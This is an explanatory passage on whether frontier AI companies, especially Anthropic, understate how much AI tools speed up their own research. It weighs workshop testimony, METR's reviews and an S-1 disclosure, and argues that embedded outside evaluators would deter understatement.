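Toner and colleagues' report draws on a closed workshop that the centre held in July 2025, in which staff of frontier companies took part. Private conversations there and elsewhere confirmed that the heavy use of AI tools that companies describe was "real and widespread, not merely marketing hype". One successful machine-learning researcher said that, on well-chosen tasks, models could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. An employee of a frontier company had used internal tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made alone.

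This testimony was a response to a suspicion of exaggeration, and it comes from a time when the models were much weaker, so it has little bearing on whether companies report too low a speedup. Employees can see how much faster their own tasks go, but they can't easily see whether the company as a whole is progressing twice as fast, or how much of that is due to computing power. Staff who sincerely believed that a published figure was too low might therefore only be overestimating their own gains, as the developers in METR's trial did.

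Anthropic has come closest to admitting that it under-reported. According to UA.News, the first amendment to its S-1 acknowledged that the company had not always identified a significant acceleration immediately and might fail to recognise one in time in future. A company that notices an acceleration late will publish findings that are too low without intending to mislead. METR's result makes this plausible, because the acceleration it measured had been under way since October 2025. Late recognition and deliberate understatement would look the same in a system card, but they differ in what the company does afterwards. Anthropic disclosed its lapse in a document that both regulators and investors read.

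METR has had more access to Anthropic's evidence than any other outside group whose reviews are public. It came nearest to a charge of understatement in its first review, when it pointed out the two errors in the February risk report that made Opus 4.6 look further from the threshold. In later reviews, METR disagreed with the company over how close the models were to the threshold. Neither METR's criticisms nor the workshop testimony amounts to an allegation that Anthropic measured one figure and published a lower one.

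Outside evaluators working inside the company would be better placed to find an understatement. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic will bring in such evaluators by itself, but makes the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing the industry depend on other companies. The evaluators' presence should discourage understatement even if they never find any. Suppose a company gains 3 units by understating and loses 20 if someone exposes it. Understating is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 15%, and evaluators who can read staff polls and benchmark scores before managers interpret them could easily push it above that. They would be less useful if the company controlled what they could publish, as Anthropic could have done with METR's first review.
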